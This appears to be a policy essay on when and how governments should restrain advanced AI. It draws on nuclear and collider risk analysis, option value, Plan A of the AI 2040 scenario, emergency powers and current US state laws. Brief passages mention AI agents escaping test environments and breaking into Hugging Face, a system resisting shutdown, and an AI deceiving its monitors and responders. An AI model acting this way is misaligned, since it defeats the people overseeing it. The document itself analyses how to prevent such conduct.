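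The nuclear figures are only as reliable as the analysis behind them. Over roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation, the world's power reactors have had five core meltdowns in the three best-known accidents, one each at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is about one per 4,000 reactor-years, while the American goal for serious core damage is no more than one per 10,000. The people responsible for Fukushima had prepared for a tsunami of less than 6 metres, but the one that hit the plant in 2011 reached about 14. They had underestimated the wave, so a more precise study of how pumps and valves fail would not have helped.

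Particle physicists faced a question closer to the one about AI, because the possible harm was the end of the world. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened near New York in 2000, some people worried that it might create strange matter that would convert the whole Earth into more of it. One group of physicists calculated that the chance was below one in 50 million over the life of the machine, and presented this as reassuring. In *A Critical Look at Risk Assessments for Global Catastrophes* (2004), Adrian Kent pointed out that with 6 billion people alive, a one in 50 million chance meant 120 expected deaths. The figure was an upper limit, and the physicists thought the true risk was far smaller, but Kent was right that nobody had explained why that limit was low enough.

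CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, published a stronger safety review for the Large Hadron Collider in 2008. Cosmic rays with energies at least as high as the collider's have been hitting the Earth for billions of years. The reviewers calculated that the Earth had already survived the equivalent of about 100,000 of the collider's entire research programmes.

This argument had two gaps. The first was that a black hole made by a cosmic ray would fly straight through the Earth, while one made in the collider might move slowly enough to stay. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano looked at white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even fast black holes, and found that these stars survive for billions of years. The second was that nobody would be alive to notice if the Earth had been destroyed, so our survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Max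 Tegmark and Bostrom addressed this in 2005 by comparing the Earth's age with that of other planets. If cosmic accidents often destroyed planets, observers should expect to find themselves on one that formed early. The Earth formed fairly late, which implied that such accidents happen to a planet less than about once in a billion years.

### What carries over to AI

As with colliders, an AI disaster would harm billions of people who never agreed to the experiment, and the people who judge its safety often want it to go ahead. Independent review is therefore valuable in both fields, as is Kent's demand that somebody state in advance what level of risk is acceptable. The possibility that a safety argument is mistaken matters at least as much for AI, because the theory of how AI systems behave is much less mature than particle physics.

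Halting AI could sacrifice cures and economic growth, whereas cancelling a collider would have lost us only some knowledge of physics. Rivals would also be tempted to cheat on a halt to AI. And unlike a tsunami, a capable AI might look for a failure in its safeguards that the safety analysis left out.

The greatest difference between AI and fields such as nuclear power and particle physics is that AI has no record from which to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. Nuclear engineers can combine thousands of observed failures of pumps, valves and generators to estimate the chance of an accident that has never happened. Physicists judging the safety of collider experiments can draw on billions of years of cosmic-ray collisions. For AI, there are records of small incidents, such as agents breaking out of their test environments, but nobody knows how often such an incident would develop into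 an irreversible loss. Each new model may also behave differently from the ones that produced the record.

Waiting for a track record would take too long to show that the risk is very small. If the annual risk were constant, ten years without a catastrophe would rule out, with 95% confidence, only risks above about 26% a year. Showing with the same confidence that the risk was below one in 10 million a year would take 30 million years without a catastrophe.

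A regulator could still adopt the nuclear rule that an operator must make the case for safety before starting up. If it also adopted the threshold of one in 10 million a year, it would in effect ban the most capable systems, because no developer could currently show that a model meets it. A regulator that chose a looser threshold would have to say openly how large a chance of permanent loss it would accept on everyone's behalf.

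## If the point of no return cannot be seen in advance, when should one act?

A government that had decided how much risk to accept would still have to choose when to act. It would give up benefits for nothing if it restrained AI too early, but if it waited too long, restraint might stop working, perhaps without anyone noticing. Influence's *February AI policy update* (2026) describes the "evidence dilemma" that the International AI Safety Report tries to help officials with, in which models are becoming more capable but evidence about their risks is slow to emerge.

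### What an open option is worth

Economists studied a similar problem in 1974. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher asked when to develop a natural area, for example by flooding a valley, if nobody yet knew how much people would later value the wilderness. People who leave the valley alone this year can still flood it next year, but they can't restore it afterwards. If they expect to learn more in the meantime, the dam's average benefits must exceed its average costs by enough to cover the value of being able to decide later, which economists call option value. Claude Henry separately reached a similar result, which he called the irreversibility effect. Sunstein's premium for keeping choices open relies on the same idea.

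The idea applies to the ability to halt AI as well as to a halt itself. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI will cause a loss of 100, and that a halt would prevent the loss but cost 20 (the units are arbitrary). A halt today would cost 20 and save only 10 on average, so it is not worthwhile. But suppose the government will find out in five years whether the danger is real, before any harm occurs. It would then halt AI only if the danger were real, so the ability to halt is worth 0.1 × (100 − 20), or 8. The government should be willing to pay up to 8 to keep that ability, even though it should not halt AI today.

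Poor evidence makes the option less valuable. If the government's tests catch only half of the real dangers and raise a false alarm in 10% of safe cases, the option is worth 4 − 1.8, or 2.2. If they raise a false alarm in 30% of safe cases, halting after every alarm would lose more than it saved, so the government would do better to ignore the alarms and the option would be worth nothing. Keeping a halt possible therefore achieves little unless somebody also develops good tests.

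### How small yearly risks add up

If the chance of crossing the point of no return is h each year, the chance of crossing it within n years is 1 − (1 − h)ⁿ. Over ten years, this is about 18% if h is 2%, and about 65% if h is 10%. The yearly risk could also rise as AI improves. If it started at 2% and grew by half each year, the chance of having crossed the point of no return would reach 50% after seven years, compared with 13% if the yearly risk stayed at 2%.

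A government can compare this risk with what it gains by waiting. In the example with good evidence, the ability to halt is worth 8, so each year of waiting loses 8 × h on average, which is 0.16 if h is 2% and 0.8 if h is 10%. Suppose the measures that would preserve the ability mean giving up 0.3 a year. Waiting another year is then worthwhile only if h is below 3.75%. If researchers would also use the year to design better measures, saving a further 0.2, the threshold rises to 6.25%.

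Nobody knows what h is, and waiting may not reveal it. If everyone could see when the point of no return was passed, ten quiet years would suggest that the yearly risk was low. But if people can pass it without noticing, those years might look the same whether h was 2% or 10%. An official who thought the two figures equally likely would use their average, 6%, and act now in the first version of the example but wait in the second. The calculation shows that a government needs a substantial reason to wait if the measures are cheap, but it can't settle the timing.

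### Barnett's case for acting early

Barnett argues that governments should act before they have clear signals, because no reliable indicator exists. Nobody knows what abilities a model will have before it is trained, or how to tell whether a system could set off dangerous AI development by itself. Barnett recommends five measures:

1. Track existing chips, crack down on smuggling, and require new chips to prove their location in order to work. Small buyers would mostly rent computing from large cloud companies instead of owning chips.
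2. Keep chipmaking concentrated, by allowing exports of the equipment only to places likely to accept inspection later.
3. Develop ways to monitor what chips are doing that would withstand an attack by a state.
4. Track AI capabilities through compulsory reporting, protection for whistleblowers, and perhaps inspectors stationed permanently at AI companies, as at American nuclear plants.
5. Pursue diplomacy, starting with the United States and China telling each other where their large data centres are and what their unreleased systems can do.

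None of these measures would halt AI development. Barnett says they would impose relatively small costs but gives no figures, and the burden probably varies a great deal between measures. Compulsory reporting mostly takes staff time, whereas a chip that stops working unless it proves its location gives somebody power over its owner.

Barnett also wants governments to be ready to restrain AI before it can automate AI research. That deadline may be close, given the acceleration METR found at Anthropic, although people still direct the research.

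Officials could also watch for an earlier threshold that is easier to detect. Stix and colleagues describe a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could get, enough access and ability to cause a loss of control once a misaligned aim or an ordinary malfunction triggers it. A power company may be unable to measure its AI's hidden abilities, but it can list what it has authorised the AI to do and remove any permission the task doesn't need. The list would not include access that the AI obtained by hacking.

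### When restraint is hard to reverse

The argument for keeping options open assumes that people could later lift the restraint, which might be difficult. A licensing system could protect a few companies from competition until nobody could challenge them, and a government that had turned its monitoring powers against its opponents would be unlikely to give those powers up. Keeping chips in the hands of large cloud companies, as Barnett advises, would make a halt easier to enforce, but it would also strengthen companies that are already very powerful.

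Suppose that preserving the ability to halt carries a 5% chance of creating a permanent monopoly or surveillance state, and that this would be as bad as the AI catastrophe in the example, a loss of 100. The expected loss is then 5, which reduces the option's value from 8 to 3. An 8% chance would reduce it to zero. Climate policy involves a similar conflict, because carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, but a country also can't recover money spent replacing power stations too early.

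Lawmakers could reduce this danger by giving each measure an expiry date, limiting monitoring to large clusters and dividing control among several institutions. But a rival state would be reluctant to give up its own AI under an agreement that might lapse in two years. The measures that are easiest to reverse are therefore better suited to keeping a halt possible than to carrying one out.

### Plan A

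*AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, recommends a much more ambitious plan. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls this Plan A and describes it as "the least bad plan we currently know of".

Under the plan Kokotajlo described in an interview with Lawfare, new AI chips would go to two kinds of data centre. Inference centres would serve customers privately, as they do today, but slow connections between their chips would make training very inefficient. Training centres would publish everything they did and host inspectors from the United States, China and other countries. Outside scientists could then check whether a training method was safe. Companies in more countries could also catch up with the leaders, so no single company or government would control the most powerful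 AI.

Plan A allows the world's computing power to grow, perhaps a hundredfold. If the agreement then broke down, a new race would go much faster than the old one. Kokotajlo guesses that ten times the computing power would make AI research about three times as fast, so a hundred times would make it about ten times as fast. At that speed, a year's progress would take about five weeks. Tom Davidson of Forethought calls the extra computing power "dry tinder". Plan A would therefore make the new data centres easy to destroy if the deal collapses, which would leave both sides with roughly the computing power they had at the start.

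This is an ingenious way to keep hardware growth reversible, but the plan's openness makes progress in training methods irreversible, because nobody can recall a method once it is public. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement feared that researchers would publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, and wanted penalties for spreading such knowledge. A defender of the plan pointed out in reply that it does try to slow the improvement of algorithms, and warned that restricting what researchers may say would probably make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another commenter thought secrecy was dangerous too, because the American and Chinese governments could each run such an algorithm without the other knowing.

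The scenario compares Plan A with four alternatives. Under Plan D, American companies race as fast as they can. Under Plan C, they slow down by a few months while staying ahead of China. Plan B adds measures to slow China against its will, which could range from strict export controls to sabotage or military strikes. Plan S shuts down development. Replying to the reader who wanted tighter restrictions, one of the scenario's authors said that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A".

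Kokotajlo may now regret the timing in the scenario, where little of importance happens until the United States and China reach a deal. He thinks serious American regulation should come first, because it would be easier to achieve and would make a deal more likely. Putting regulation first brings Plan A closer to Barnett's advice. Both depend on leaders accepting a danger that many of them do not yet believe in. Another reader of the announcement noted that the scenario never spells out its political assumptions.

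### Preparing for an emergency

Governments can prepare for an emergency without first agreeing on how likely it is. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) suggested that the United States learn from counter-terrorism and pandemic planning, where experts prepare for threats without knowing what form they will take or when they will come.

A 2025 RAND study by Somani, Friedman and colleagues, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found that no clear threshold exists for treating a loss of control as an emergency. Experts also disagree about which capabilities could lead to a loss of control and which warning signs are best. OpenAI's response to the June alarm shows why this matters. The company did not stop its agents, and two weeks later they broke into Hugging Face. Somani and colleagues recommend shared criteria for detection, compulsory reporting,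 and escalation procedures that AI companies rehearse regularly.

Countries differ in how much attention they give to loss of control. China's standards body TC260 added "prevent loss of control" to its governance principles in 2025, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). South Korea's AI Safety Institute includes loss of control in its mandate, while *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* reports that its American counterpart focuses mainly on risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

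In September 2025, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, argued that ministers needed new emergency powers. According to Burges Salmon's *Preparing for AI emergencies*, these would let the government demand information from AI companies, direct their actions and, if necessary, restrict access to their models. Tommy Shaffer Shane, who wrote the think tank's report, told TIME that the government might otherwise be "scrambling to find levers" in laws that are 20 or 50 years old. Gruetzemacher lists a 2026 follow-up by Shane and two colleagues on gaps in the government's ability to deal with loss of control.

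The British government says it will legislate "on the basis of evidence where any serious gaps exist", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*. This is reasonable for rules that would burden companies every day, but less so for emergency powers. Without waiting for an incident, officials can read the existing laws and hold an exercise to find out whether they have the authority to restrict a model.

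### What current laws provide

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects whistleblowers and requires the developers of the largest models to publish safety frameworks and report certain incidents, including loss of control. Developers normally have 15 days to report an incident, but only 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company the act covers. Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and will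 require annual independent audits from 2028, the first such requirement in any state.

California's law gives officials no power to order a shutdown, and neither of these accounts describes such a power in the New York or Illinois law. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and fine the company if it does not comply. But withdrawing a model from the European market would not stop the company from running it elsewhere. In the United States, the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that has not become law, would create a power to order shutdowns.

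Incident reports help governments learn from failures, but they may come too late to help contain one. OpenAI linked the Hugging Face attack to its agents a week after the attack ended. Counted from then, a 72-hour reporting deadline would have fallen on 23 July and a 15-day deadline on 4 August.

Expectations about which laws are politically possible can quickly become outdated. In early 2025, 24 American experts assessed 11 kinds of measure for *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026). They considered mandatory audits and safety standards among the least promising, and preferred voluntary standards and incentives to find and disclose risks. About 17 months later, Illinois made audits mandatory. The experts' doubts about comprehensive federal action have held up better.

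### The case against early restraint

Restraint delays any benefits AI would bring. Suppose advanced AI would save a million lives a year. A ten-year halt would then mean 10 million more deaths, the same as the expected toll from a 0.125% chance of killing all 8 billion people alive. On these numbers, the halt is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 0.125 percentage points. People who expect a halt to lower the risk by several points will accept the delay, but those who think the danger is remote, or that a halt would fail, will not. This objection applies much less to Barnett's five measures, which would let AI development continue.

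False alarms are a more serious problem for a policy of acting early. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor describe a hospital tool for predicting sepsis that missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. An early-warning system for AI could fail in both ways, and officials who had shut down a harmless model might hesitate when a dangerous one appeared. Stix and colleagues worry that vague definitions of loss of control will lead people to raise false alarms. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* found most components of a loss of control only weakly plausible, and recommends better measurement to avoid both overreaction and inaction.

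Societal resilience is worth building even when nobody can see the point of no return, because stronger hospitals and better-defended computers are useful whether that point is two years away or twenty. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) also argues that limiting who can build AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that it blocks good uses along with harmful ones. Yet Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan regard resilience as the most neglected defence. Gruetzemacher gives the example of research on how to feed people after a global catastrophe, which no state has acted on.

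*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) applies a similar idea to national security. It proposes that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, rather than race towards advanced AI or restrict it. Leaders who expect their country to survive a rival's breakthrough have less reason to rush or to attack first.

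Resilience can also delay the point of no return. A country whose hospitals can work without AI for a month can still order a shutdown when a more dependent country could not. But resilience takes years to build, and it might not be enough against a system far more capable than its opponents. Supporters of restraint and supporters of resilience therefore compete for money and attention more than they contradict each other.

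### Where each kind of effort helps

The four kinds of effort are useful in different situations.

| Situation | Prevention | Detection | Response | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips too widespread to track | Works only before they spread | Finds large sites, may miss small ones | Can close the sites people find | Limits what a secret project could damage |
| Copies outside anyone's control | Keeps weights from escaping | Finds the machines to clean | Easiest while copies are few | Leaves fewer machines to break into |
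| A system able to resist shutdown | Offers the best chance | Helps only while the system is weak | Costly and may fail | Physical shutoffs may keep it beatable |
| A society unwilling to switch off | Keeps AI out of critical services | Drills reveal dependence | Needs leaders willing to act | Makes a shutdown bearable |
| A dangerous system nobody has noticed | Comes too late | Has to come first | Cannot start until someone finds it | Helps even if nobody finds it |

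*Signals in the Noise* recommends monitoring AI systems in use for signs of trouble, because regulators usually improve their rules by learning from failures, and they may not get that chance after a loss of control.

Detection and response also depend on each other, because better monitoring alone does not prevent a catastrophe if responders have no way to stop the incidents it finds. Suppose that prevention fails 20% of the time, that monitors miss half of the resulting incidents, that responders fail to stop half of those they know about, and that resilience fails to prevent a catastrophe in 80% of the incidents nobody stops. The chance of catastrophe is 0.2 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) × 0.8, or 12%. Halving the failure rate of either monitoring or response lowers it to 10%, and halving both lowers it to 7%.

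Halving the failures of either prevention or resilience would lower the figure to 6%, but that may be much harder. The calculation also assumes that the layers fail independently. An AI that deceived its monitors might also deceive the responders, which would make the true risk higher. This makes food stocks and manual shutoffs especially valuable, because they can still work after an AI has fooled everyone watching it.
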